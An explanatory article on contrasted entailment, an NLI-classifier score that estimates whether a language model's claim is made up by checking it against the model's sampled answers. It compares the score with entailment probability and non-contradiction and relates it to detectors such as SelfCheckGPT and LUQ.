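# Contrasted entailment: leaving out the neutral class when checking a claim against a model's sampled answers

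## How can a model's other answers show whether a claim is made up?

Contrasted entailment is a score for estimating whether a claim in a language model's answer is true without looking anything up. A checker gives the same model the same prompt several more times. A natural language inference classifier then estimates the probability that each new answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Contrasted entailment is the probability of support divided by the combined probability of support and contradiction, leaving out the probability of neither. Researchers use it and similar scores to detect hallucinations.

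*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) defines a hallucination as any nonfactual content. Such content is troublesome because it usually sounds as plausible as the true sentences around it.

Leading models still make up many claims. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model based on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its benchmark of factual questions. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Rates vary widely between models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, lists 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for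 Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and 11% of the remaining 42% comes to about five wrong answers per hundred questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) filtered the questions in *AA-Omniscience* to challenge the best current models and tested recall without search tools, so the figures describe guessing at the limits of a model's knowledge more than everyday use.

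### Why repeated answers carry information

Comparing a claim with a trusted text can show that it is false, but often no such text is available. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that companies also use language models at too large a scale for people to check every answer. An alternative is to look for signs of uncertainty in the model's own output.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two unfinished sentences to explain where the signs of a made-up claim come from. Given "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one, because Messi probably appeared many times in its training text. Given "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be nearly equal across many professions. The model still has to produce a word, and that word is likely to be wrong.

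A checker with access to those probabilities could read the model's uncertainty directly, but many commercial models return only text. The checker can get at the same information by sampling several answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero the model takes the most probable token, and above zero it draws among the candidates. Repeated draws mostly agree when one token is much more probable than the others, and they vary more as the probabilities become more even. Over a whole passage, facts that the model learned well therefore tend to recur from one answer to the next, while invented details tend to change and may contradict each other.

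Manakul and colleagues drew 20 extra answers for each passage, but fewer may be enough. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a large comparison of detection methods, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers and found negligible gains beyond the fifth for methods that compare sentences or claims with sampled text.

### One biography, start to finish

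Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of Ingrid Solberg, a botanist invented for this example. The answer to check, the *original response*, reads: "Ingrid Solberg was a Norwegian botanist. She came from Bergen and died in 1932." The same prompt then yields three *sampled responses*:

1. "Ingrid Solberg, a Norwegian botanist from Bergen, died in 1947."
2. "The Norwegian botanist Ingrid Solberg came from Bergen and catalogued the mosses of the west coast."
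3. "Ingrid Solberg was a Norwegian botanist. She came from Bergen and died in 1928."

The next step splits the original response into *units*, each scored separately. A unit can be a sentence, which ordinary software can extract, or a *claim*, a short statement of a single fact, which usually takes another language model to extract. The biography has two sentences and four claims. The choice matters because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence false. If Solberg did come from Bergen but died in some other year, the second sentence would be false, and a reader could not tell from its low score which half to distrust. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies written by the model Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72% of the claims passed but only 46% of the sentences did.

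Each unit now meets each sampled response. The classifier returns a probability that the response supports the unit, and the average over the responses is the unit's score. With invented but typical numbers, the four claims come out like this:

| Claim | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Unit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg was Norwegian | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Solberg was a botanist | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
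| Solberg came from Bergen | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Solberg died in 1932 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

For a unit s and m sampled responses y₁ to yₘ, the score is (1/m) × Σ η(yⱼ, s), where η is whichever measure of agreement the method uses. Comparing units with whole sampled responses in this way is called *unit-response scoring*. The table uses the simplest measure, the probability of support.

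The death year gets a very low score, as it should if the model made it up. Samples 1 and 3 contradict it by giving other years. Sample 2 is a *silent sample*, one that neither supports nor contradicts the claim, but it lowers the average almost as much as the contradictions do. Contrasted entailment treats silence differently from contradiction, and most of the disagreement about the score is about whether it should.

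A *response-level score* is one number for the whole answer, usually the mean of the unit scores, which here is 0.73. Bouchard and colleagues also tried using the lowest unit score. It matched factual accuracy less well than the mean did, since one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the rest of a long answer, but they note that a cautious user might still prefer it where any unsupported claim is dangerous.

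The simplest way to use the scores is to flag every unit below some threshold for a person to review. Another is to delete the low-scoring claims and have a language model rewrite the answer from what remains. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% for all the claims to about 90% for those that remained. Discarding claims makes the biography shorter and presumably removes some true claims along with the false ones.

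### The classifier in the middle

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The first text is called the *premise* and the second the *hypothesis*. For example, the premise could be the first sampled response, "Ingrid Solberg, a Norwegian botanist from Bergen, died in 1947."

- "Ingrid Solberg was a scientist" follows from it. The class is *entailment*.
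- "Ingrid Solberg died in 1932" cannot be true if the premise is. The class is *contradiction*.
- "Ingrid Solberg studied in Copenhagen" might be true or false for all the premise tells us. The class is *neutral*.

Entailment depends on the order of the two texts. "Solberg was a botanist" entails "Solberg was a scientist," but not the other way around. Manakul and colleagues' method and Bouchard and colleagues' unit-response scoring both use the sampled response as the premise and the unit being checked as the hypothesis. Reversing the order would mean testing whether one short claim supports an entire biography, which it hardly ever does.

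The classifiers in this work are small by current standards. Both groups used versions of DeBERTa, a language model that reads text and does not write it, trained further on MNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs with human labels. For each pair, the classifier computes three raw numbers called *logits*, one per class: z_e for entailment, z_n for neutral and z_c for contradiction. A logit can be any positive or negative number, and a higher one means that the class fits better. The *softmax* function turns the three into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For entailment:

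p_e = exp(z_e) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c))

The formulas for p_n and p_c have the same denominator, so the three probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the second sampled response, which doesn't mention the death year, gives logits of 1 for entailment, 3 for neutral and 0 for contradiction when the hypothesis states that year. The exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum gives p_e = 0.11, p_n = 0.84 and p_c = 0.04. Neutral has the highest probability, so this is a *neutral verdict*. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them.

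Because the three probabilities sum to 1, a low entailment probability can mean either that the classifier found a contradiction or that it put most of the probability on neutral. A low contradiction probability is just as ambiguous, so there are several ways to turn the three numbers into one score. *Entailment probability* is p_e itself, *non-contradiction* is 1 − p_c, and *contrasted entailment* leaves out p_n.

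### Grading a detector

To test whether any of these scores works, researchers need to know which claims are true. They usually follow *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023), which breaks an answer into atomic facts, the same thing as the claims above, and checks each one against a chosen source of knowledge, commonly Wikipedia. An answer's FActScore is the fraction of its facts that the source supports. If the source supported three of the four claims about Solberg, the answer would score 0.75.

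*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the procedure: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. None of these holds perfectly. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the Wikipedia article happens to omit it. Min and colleagues add that the procedure measures precision but not recall, so a model can score higher by writing less.

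Bouchard and colleagues had a language model do this grading on two sets of prompts. One asks for 500 biographies. The other, which they built themselves, has 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They dropped subjective claims because no reference text can settle them. They scored the detectors against the resulting labels, so the grading model's mistakes affect every figure based on them.

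Once each unit has been labelled true or false, the most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true unit scores above a randomly chosen false one. If three true claims score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.40, and two false claims score 0.60 and 0.02, there are six true-false pairs. The true claim scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. In the experiments of Bouchard and colleagues, the best detector for claims reached between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the prompts, while no detector for sentences exceeded 0.72. These detectors can help a reader decide what to check first, but they are far from reliable.

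AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it, even though a claim that scored 0.9 would now score 0.45. For a user who wants to read the score as a probability, the relevant measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups units with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its units that are correct. If claims with scores around 0.9 turn out to be true 70% of the time, the gap for that group is about 0.2. ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size, and zero is perfect. Most of the claim detectors that Bouchard and colleagues tested rarely had an ECE below 0.1.

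A long answer is seldom entirely true or false, so researchers judge a response-level score by its correlation with the share of the answer's units that passed grading. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. The best methods reached 0.60 to 0.74 on the biographies, depending on the model, and only 0.37 to 0.62 on the science and geography questions.

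### Errors that repeat

Checking a claim against sampled answers works only if made-up details vary between answers, and sometimes they don't. If the model gave 1932 as Solberg's death year in every answer and the year was wrong, p_e would be close to 1 and p_c close to 0 for each sample, so entailment probability, non-contradiction and contrasted entailment would all be near 1. Changing how the neutral class is handled can't help, because every sample gives the same wrong year.

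Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They put short factual questions to Qwen and Llama models, drew 15 samples for each wrong answer, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Across nine model sizes, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. This suggests that larger models make fewer mistakes, but that sampling fails to detect a greater share of them.

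Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied across samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. This partly follows from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, and a method that treats agreement as a sign of truth is bound to rate those errors as likely to be true. The finding about model size does not have that problem, but it comes from one-line answers, and a biography with dozens of claims may have a different mix of errors.

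Self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B, a larger model, repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. Tan and colleagues used this to build a detector that also draws on a second model's internal states as it processes the answer. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Llama3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. Unlike sampling, this detector requires labelled answers for training and a second model whose internal states can be inspected.

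## What is contrasted entailment, and how does it differ from entailment probability and non-contradiction?

Entailment probability, non-contradiction and contrasted entailment are all close to 1 when every sampled response repeats a claim, and close to 0 when every sample contradicts it. They differ in how they treat the neutral probability, which is usually large when a sample leaves the claim out.

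Bouchard and colleagues define each score for a single pair of texts (here, one sampled response and one unit). The last column below shows the scores for the sampled biography of Ingrid Solberg that leaves out her death year, for which the classifier gave p_e = 0.11, p_n = 0.84 and p_c = 0.04.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment probability | p_e | 0.11 |
| Contrasted entailment | p_e / (p_e + p_c) | 0.73 |
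| Non-contradiction | 1 − p_c | 0.96 |

The same classifier output can therefore look like strong evidence against the claim or strong evidence for it, depending on the formula.

The names don't always refer to these exact formulas. CVS Health's *Entailment Probability*, a documentation page for the software toolkit that Bouchard and colleagues built, defines the score for whole short answers as the average of the probability that the sampled answer entails the original and the probability that the original entails the sampled answer. CVS Health's *Non-Contradiction Probability* also averages over both directions, but uses the probability of contradiction. Unit-response scoring uses only one direction.

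### Why the neutral logit cancels out

Call the denominator that the three softmax formulas share D, so that D = exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c). Putting those formulas into the definition of contrasted entailment gives

p_e / (p_e + p_c) = [exp(z_e) / D] / [exp(z_e) / D + exp(z_c) / D] = exp(z_e) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The neutral logit z_n appears only in D, and D cancels. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_e) then leaves

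contrasted entailment = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_e − z_c)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between two logits. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, write the score in terms of the logits. Manakul and colleagues use the complement, with exp(z_c) in the numerator, because their score measures how likely a sentence is to be made up.

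The Solberg example had logits of 1 for entailment, 3 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Changing only the neutral logit moves the other two scores a long way and leaves contrasted entailment where it was:

| Neutral logit | p_n | Entailment probability | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 8 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |

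Contrasted entailment is also the conditional probability of entailment given that the verdict is not neutral, since p_e + p_c = 1 − p_n and it therefore equals p_e / (1 − p_n). Suppose a classifier picked 100 verdicts at random according to its probabilities, and 97 were neutral, two were entailment and one was contradiction. Contrasted entailment would be 2/3, based on three of the 100 verdicts.

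The ratio does not determine the neutral probability. The Hugging Face page for *deberta-v3-large-mnli* describes the classifier that Manakul and colleagues used, which was trained on all three labels and then had its neutral output removed. In the page's example, the premise is that a footballer will remain team captain following reports about his private life, and the hypothesis is that he has a personal issue. The classifier returns 0.708 for entailment and 0.292 for contradiction, so the two logits differ by ln(0.708 / 0.292), or about 0.89. Before the neutral output was removed, the entailment probability could have been 0.64, with a neutral probability of 0.1, or 0.07, with a neutral probability of 0.9.

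The same calculation is also used outside hallucination detection. Hugging Face's sample code for *bart-large-mnli* uses an NLI classifier to label a text by topic. The text is the premise, and the hypothesis is a sentence such as "This text is about politics." The code drops the neutral logit and applies softmax to the other two. A two-way choice is natural here because a topic label either fits a text or doesn't. It is less natural when the premise is a biography and the hypothesis is a claim that the biography doesn't mention.

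Some detectors use the logit difference directly, without the logistic function. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) has the model answer a question again after an opening such as "I am not sure," and scores the new answer against the original by z_c − z_e. For a single comparison, this ranks answers in exactly the reverse order of contrasted entailment, because the logistic function always rises with the difference. Averages over several samples can disagree, because the logistic function limits how far one very confident comparison can outweigh the rest. If z_e − z_c is 10 for one sample and −2 for another, the mean difference is 4, which the logistic function turns into 0.98. Averaging the two contrasted entailment scores, 1.00 and 0.12, gives 0.56.

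### The order of the three scores

The sum p_e + p_c is at most 1, so dividing p_e by it cannot make p_e smaller. This shows that entailment probability never exceeds contrasted entailment. Dividing p_c by the same sum cannot make p_c smaller either, and p_c / (p_e + p_c) is 1 minus contrasted entailment. So p_c ≤ 1 − contrasted entailment, which rearranges to contrasted entailment ≤ 1 − p_c. Together:

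p_e ≤ p_e / (p_e + p_c) ≤ 1 − p_c

Non-contradiction exceeds entailment probability by 1 − p_c − p_e, which is p_n. When the neutral probability is zero, all three scores are equal. When it is 0.97, entailment probability and non-contradiction are 0.97 apart, and contrasted entailment can be anywhere between them. Contrasted entailment lies between the other two scores for each sample, so its mean also lies between their means.

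A threshold that suits one score will therefore usually be wrong for another. If a checker flags every unit below 0.5, entailment probability flags at least as many units as contrasted entailment, which flags at least as many as non-contradiction. Bouchard and colleagues tested how much F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, falls when a detector uses a threshold tuned for another, although they did not try a swap among these three scores. On biographies by Llama-4-Maverick, sentence-response scoring with entailment probability reached an F1 of 0.625 with its own threshold, but only 0.403 with one tuned for a detector that turns sentences into questions and compares the answers. For claim detectors, F1 fell by less than 0.1 in the same test. They advise retuning the threshold on labelled data after switching to a different score.

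The inequality compares three scores for the same unit. It doesn't determine how any one score ranks different units, and AUROC depends entirely on that ranking.

### A credit for neutral

All three scores are versions of one formula. Let v be the credit that a score gives to neutral probability, from 0 (as bad as a contradiction) to 1 (as good as support). Then

score = (1 − p_n) × contrasted entailment + p_n × v

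Contrasted entailment is p_e / (1 − p_n), where p_e, p_n and p_c are the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction. It, entailment probability and non-contradiction can all be written as p_e + v·p_n, where v is the weight given to the neutral probability. The score is entailment probability, p_e, when v = 0 and non-contradiction, p_e + p_n = 1 − p_c, when v = 1. It is contrasted entailment when v equals contrasted entailment, because p_e is (1 − p_n) times that value and the second term adds the remaining p_n times it.

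So leaving out the neutral class still counts part of the neutral probability as entailment, and that part varies from sample to sample. This amounts to assuming that the neutral probability would divide between entailment and contradiction in the same ratio as the probability already on those two classes. For Solberg's death year, the classifier put 0.11 on entailment and 0.04 on contradiction, a split of about 73 to 27, and contrasted entailment applies that split to the 0.84 on neutral. The larger the neutral probability, the less probability there is on the other two classes to base the split on.

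The neutral probability can also be given a fixed credit. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides a text into chunks and subtracts the highest contradiction probability from the highest entailment probability. If every chunk is mostly neutral, both probabilities are low and the score is close to zero, the middle of its range from −1 to 1. With a single chunk, adding 1 to the score and halving the result gives p_e + p_n / 2, which is the formula above with v fixed at one half.

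### Two claims against three samples

Suppose that another biography of Solberg contains two claims. Claim A is that she once lectured in Copenhagen. One sampled response states this and two leave it out. Claim B is that she was born in 1871. Two samples give that year and one gives 1874. With invented probabilities, the scores are:

| Claim and sample | p_e, p_n, p_c | Entailment probability | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
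|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stated | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A, left out | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| A, left out | 0.01, 0.97, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Mean for A | | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| B, stated | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B, stated | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B, contradicted | 0.03, 0.07, 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Mean for B | | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

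Entailment probability puts B far ahead because two samples support it and only one supports A. Non-contradiction puts A far ahead because no sample contradicts it. Contrasted entailment produces a tie. The two silent samples for A score 0.67 and 0.33, so together they count the same as one sample that supports the claim and one that contradicts it. Which ranking is best is an empirical question that depends on whether a model's other samples tend to leave out claims it made up.

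The choice of score can determine whether a filter keeps a claim. In CVS Health's *Long-Text Uncertainty Quantification*, a demonstration of the toolkit, the default filter deletes claims that score below 1/3. Claim A has an entailment probability of 0.31, so the filter would delete it under that score but keep it under the other two. It would keep claim B under all three.

In the demonstration, GPT-4o wrote a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand, and the toolkit compared its 22 claims with five sampled responses using entailment probability. Her birth date scored 0.95. The filter deleted 13 claims, including one that she became commander of a special operations unit in 2013, which scored 0.01, and one that she "is known for her dignity," which scored 0.17. Other samples could easily give a different post or year for the appointment. A sample is unlikely to deny that the queen is dignified,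 so that claim probably scored low because most samples left it out. A mean entailment probability cannot distinguish contradiction from omission, though printing non-contradiction next to it would help.

### Averaging ratios or pooling probabilities

There are two ways to apply the contrasted entailment formula to several samples. Bouchard and colleagues compute the ratio for each sample and average the ratios. So does LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.luq*, from another toolkit for measuring uncertainty. The alternative is to pool the probabilities first, adding up p_e and p_c over all the samples and taking a single ratio at the end:

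pooled ratio = Σ p_e / (Σ p_e + Σ p_c)

For claim B this makes almost no difference. The sums are 1.83 and 0.94, and the pooled ratio is 0.66, the same as the average of the ratios. For claim A the sums are 0.93 and 0.05, so the pooled ratio is 0.95 instead of 0.66.

The gap comes from how the samples are weighted. Pooling is equivalent to a weighted average of the per-sample ratios, with each sample weighted by 1 − p_n, the probability that its verdict is not neutral. For claim A these weights are 0.92, 0.03 and 0.03, so the sample that states the claim has 94% of the total weight. A plain average gives each sample a third, so the two samples that the classifier rates as almost certainly neutral have two thirds of the weight, even though the neutral class is left out of each ratio.

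In *AGSC*, a method for judging long answers, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that removing neutral strengthens the lean toward entailment or contradiction "without reversing its polarity." This is correct for a single comparison, since the ratio is above 0.5 exactly when p_e is greater than p_c, but it can fail for an average. For example, if one sample has entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and two silent samples each have (0.001, 0.990, 0.009), the mean entailment probability is 0.30 and the mean contradiction probability is only 0.01. Together, the samples lean strongly toward the claim. Yet the three ratios are 0.98, 0.10 and 0.10, and their average is 0.39, which favors contradiction. Calculating a single ratio from the mean probabilities gives 0.96.

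Luo and colleagues use both orders of calculation. They average the ratios to get their support score, but to decide whether a sentence is mainly neutral, they first average the three probabilities over the samples. For claim A, these averages would be 0.31 for entailment, 0.67 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, which describe the claim better than any single ratio could.

Pooling measures how one-sided the evidence is but ignores how much of it there is. If one sample states a claim and the other nineteen leave it out, the claim can score about as high as one that all twenty state, provided that p_e and p_c are very small for those nineteen. This is a serious drawback for a detector meant to catch details that appear in only one answer.

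Manakul and colleagues deal with both problems in a variant of SelfCheckGPT that uses question answering instead of NLI. One model writes multiple-choice questions about a sentence, and another answers them from the original response and from each sample. A sample with the same answer adds to a count of matches, N_m, and a sample with a different answer adds to a count of mismatches, N_n. Each sample adds only as much as the estimated probability that it contains an answer at all, so a silent sample adds almost nothing. With the constants that Manakul and colleagues chose, the probability that the sentence is false is

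4^N_n / (4^N_m + 4^N_n)

This is 0.5 when there is no usable sample, 0.2 after one match and about 0.015 after three. One supporting sample therefore counts, but less than three do. In tests on GPT-3 biographies, weighting samples by answerability raised the correlation with human ratings of whole passages from 0.56 to 0.61. The gain suggests that samples that don't address a claim should get less weight, though the method tested did not use an entailment classifier.

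### When both probabilities are tiny

Giving silent samples full weight matters more because they don't reliably score 0.5. The two silent samples for claim A differ by only 0.01 in p_e and 0.01 in p_c, but their ratios are 0.67 and 0.33. If both had been (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), the average for claim A would have been 0.77. If both had been (0.01, 0.97, 0.02), it would have been 0.55. In either case, the mean entailment probability would have stayed at 0.31, and non-contradiction would have moved by less than 0.01.

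With p_c held fixed, contrasted entailment changes with p_e at the rate p_c / (p_e + p_c)². When both probabilities are 0.45, the rate is about 0.6, so a small error in p_e causes a smaller error in the score. The rate rises to 25 when both are 0.01 and to 250 when both are 0.001. Entailment probability always changes at a rate of 1. How much harm the extra sensitivity does in practice depends on how close neutral probabilities get to 1 on real data.

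Rounding can make the problem worse. If software stores a silent sample as (0.00, 1.00, 0.00), the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Computing the score from the logits avoids this. It also avoids the steep rates above, since the score changes by at most a quarter of any change in z_e − z_c. But the score is meaningful only if the logit difference is still meaningful when neutral is by far the most probable class.

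There is reason to doubt that it does, because these classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for each training example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. When the correct label is neutral, the loss is −log p_n, which depends on p_e and p_c only through their sum, so (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.97, 0.02) incur the same loss. Neutral examples therefore don't directly train the classifier on which of the two small probabilities should be larger. The difference may still carry some information learned from the other examples. For instance, a biography that places Solberg in Denmark for several years might slightly raise the probability of entailment for the lecture in Copenhagen.

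Methods that keep only the highest ratio are especially likely to mistake an unrelated sample for support. In matched-sentence scoring, Zhang and colleagues compare a sentence with every sentence of a sampled response and keep the highest ratio. Luo and colleagues do the same with overlapping chunks of text. Suppose a sampled response has ten sentences and none of them is about the claim. If the ten ratios were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the highest would average 10/11, or 0.91, and the sample would look like strong support. The highest plain entailment probability among the same ten pairs would still be very small.

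## Which detection methods use it, and do they compute the same thing?

Two well-known detectors, SelfCheckGPT and LUQ, use this ratio, though neither calls it contrasted entailment. SelfCheckGPT reports the contradiction share and LUQ the entailment share. AGSC, a more recent method by Luo and colleagues, also uses the ratio. Several software packages include a detector named SelfCheckGPT or LUQ that computes something else, so two published results for "LUQ" may have been calculated differently.

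### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT is a set of five detectors, and the NLI variant uses sentences as its units. With N samples, Manakul and colleagues define a sentence's score as

(1/N) × Σ exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

Each term is one minus contrasted entailment. A score near 0 means the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means they contradict it. A passage's score is the mean of its sentence scores.

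Manakul and colleagues point out that this normalisation ignores the neutral class and keeps the score between 0 and 1. A three-class contradiction probability also lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is no reason to leave neutral out. Leaving it out does change the meaning of a low score. A three-class contradiction probability can be close to 0 just because the sampled answer doesn't address the claim, while the two-class score is close to 0 only when the entailment logit is well above the contradiction logit.

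Without the neutral class, a sample that doesn't address a claim can be scored as almost certainly contradicting it, as happens in an example that Manakul and colleagues give for their software. The example checks the sentence "He is the host of The Savage Nation," about the radio host Michael Alan Weiner, against three samples. One gives the show's name as *The Savage Country*, one has Weiner working at *The New York Times*, and one mentions a PhD from MIT but no show. The sentence scores 0.975, which is the average of three terms, one for each sample. The terms add up to about 2.925 and none can exceed 1, so the sample that mentions no show must have scored at least 0.925.

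Another variant in the same package uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each sample supports the sentence. A "no" counts as 1, so a sample that doesn't address the claim should always count fully against the sentence. The NLI variant has no fixed rule for such samples.

### LUQ and its variants

Zhang and colleagues designed LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification) because earlier methods compared whole answers with each other, and nearly all long answers to the same question came out as similar. LUQ splits each answer into sentences, computes contrasted entailment for each sentence against another answer, and averages the scores.

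It also scores more responses. SelfCheckGPT scores only the original response. LUQ puts the original response in a pool with its n samples and scores every member of the pool against the other n. If C(r) is the average contrasted entailment for the sentences of response r, then

LUQ uncertainty = 1 − (1 / (n + 1)) × Σ C(r)

With ten samples, LUQ averages over 110 ordered pairs of responses, while SelfCheckGPT averages over ten. The larger average should be less noisy, but it measures the model's uncertainty about the question more than the quality of one answer. Suppose the original response has a C of 0.5 because it contains several odd claims, while each of the ten samples has a C of 0.9. SelfCheckGPT would give the original response a score of 0.5, but LUQ's uncertainty would be only 0.14.

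A score for the whole question is useful for choosing between models. In LUQ-Ensemble, Zhang and colleagues put the same question to several models and return the answer from the model with the lowest uncertainty.

LUQ has two finer-grained variants. LUQ-Atomic uses ChatGPT to break each response into claims and scores those instead of sentences. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may give LUQ-Atomic an unfair advantage in tests, because FActScore, which grades the answers, also uses ChatGPT to extract claims. LUQ-Pair still scores sentences, but it also splits the other response into sentences and uses matched-sentence scoring. It does this to give the classifier short premises, which the classifier handles more accurately.

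If every response has M sentences, LUQ-Pair needs M times as many comparisons as LUQ. The number rises quickly with smaller units. Bouchard and colleagues considered matching claims with claims but left it out. With about 25 claims per response and ten samples, it would have taken some 6,250 comparisons per prompt, against 250 for comparing claims with whole samples. Zhang and colleagues recommend plain LUQ for general use. Where accuracy matters more than time, they recommend LUQ-Atomic, or LUQ-Pair if the budget doesn't cover the extra ChatGPT calls that LUQ-Atomic needs.

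### Does it matter which side of the ratio a method uses?

Zhang and colleagues score entailment instead of contradiction because a response that doesn't contradict a sentence may still be irrelevant to it, and irrelevance is a sign of uncertainty.

This is a good reason to prefer p_e to 1 − p_c when the neutral class is kept. For one of the samples that left out Solberg's lecture in Copenhagen, p_e was 0.02 and 1 − p_c was 0.99. But LUQ has already removed the neutral class, so the two remaining probabilities add up to 1, and an irrelevant response gets the same score with either measure. For that sample, the probabilities are 0.67 for entailment and 0.33 for contradiction, so both measures give 0.67.

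Averaging preserves the relation, since the mean of 1 − x is 1 minus the mean of x. With the same samples, sentences and classifier, LUQ's confidence in the original response, C, is therefore one minus SelfCheckGPT's passage score. The two rank answers identically and correlate equally strongly with accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues list two differences between SelfCheckGPT and LUQ: SelfCheckGPT computes contradiction, and it scores only the original response. Only the second makes a difference to the scores. In their tests, LUQ's correlation with accuracy was somewhat stronger than SelfCheckGPT's, and that gain must come from averaging over all the responses, unless the two implementations also differed in some other way.

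### Two classes or three?

SelfCheckGPT's classifier returns only two probabilities, but it was not trained on just two classes, according to Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*. Hugging Face dates the classifier to July 2023 and this explanation to January 2024, about six months later.

Training on two classes instead of three can mean two different things. One is to discard the neutral examples and train on the rest. This is closer to removing the neutral output than it may seem. For a pair whose correct label is entailment, the three-class loss is −log p_e. Since p_e equals (1 − p_n) times contrasted entailment, the loss splits into two parts:

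−log p_e = −log(1 − p_n) − log(contrasted entailment)

The part with p_n penalises the classifier for rating the pair as neutral. The rest is the loss a two-class classifier would have on the same pair. The loss on contradiction pairs splits the same way, and the loss on neutral pairs is just −log p_n. Three-class training therefore fits the ratio to the same examples two-class training would use. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both would learn the same ratio. In practice they can differ, because the neutral examples also change the layers that all three outputs share.

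The other kind of two-class classifier merges neutral with contradiction into a single class, "not entailed." It learns to estimate plain entailment probability. For the sampled biography that leaves out Ingrid Solberg's death year, it should return about 0.11, whereas contrasted entailment is 0.73. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "two-class NLI classifier" which score a detector computes.

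SelfCheckGPT's classifier has no neutral output, so it can't be used to compute the true entailment probability or non-contradiction. Someone who subtracts its contradiction probability from one to get non-contradiction will get contrasted entailment instead.

This classifier also takes the hypothesis before the premise, the reverse of the usual order for models trained on MNLI. A programmer who replaces it with one that uses the usual order has to swap the two texts.

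### Where the name comes from

Bouchard and colleagues call the formula "contrasted entailment" and credit it to two earlier papers that used other names. Manakul and colleagues call the value they compute the probability of contradiction, and Zhang and colleagues call theirs the probability of entailment. It is unclear whether anyone used the term "contrasted entailment" before Bouchard and colleagues.

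The name "contrasted entailment" distinguishes the ratio from p_e, which people also call the probability of entailment. Bouchard and colleagues needed the distinction because their scheme describes a detector by its unit, what it compares the unit with, and its measure of agreement. LUQ uses contrasted entailment to compare sentences with whole samples. LUQ-Atomic compares claims with whole samples, and LUQ-Pair compares sentences with sentences. Replacing the ratio with p_e or 1 − p_c gives new detectors that differ from the old ones only in how they treat the neutral class, as a fair test of contrasted entailment requires.

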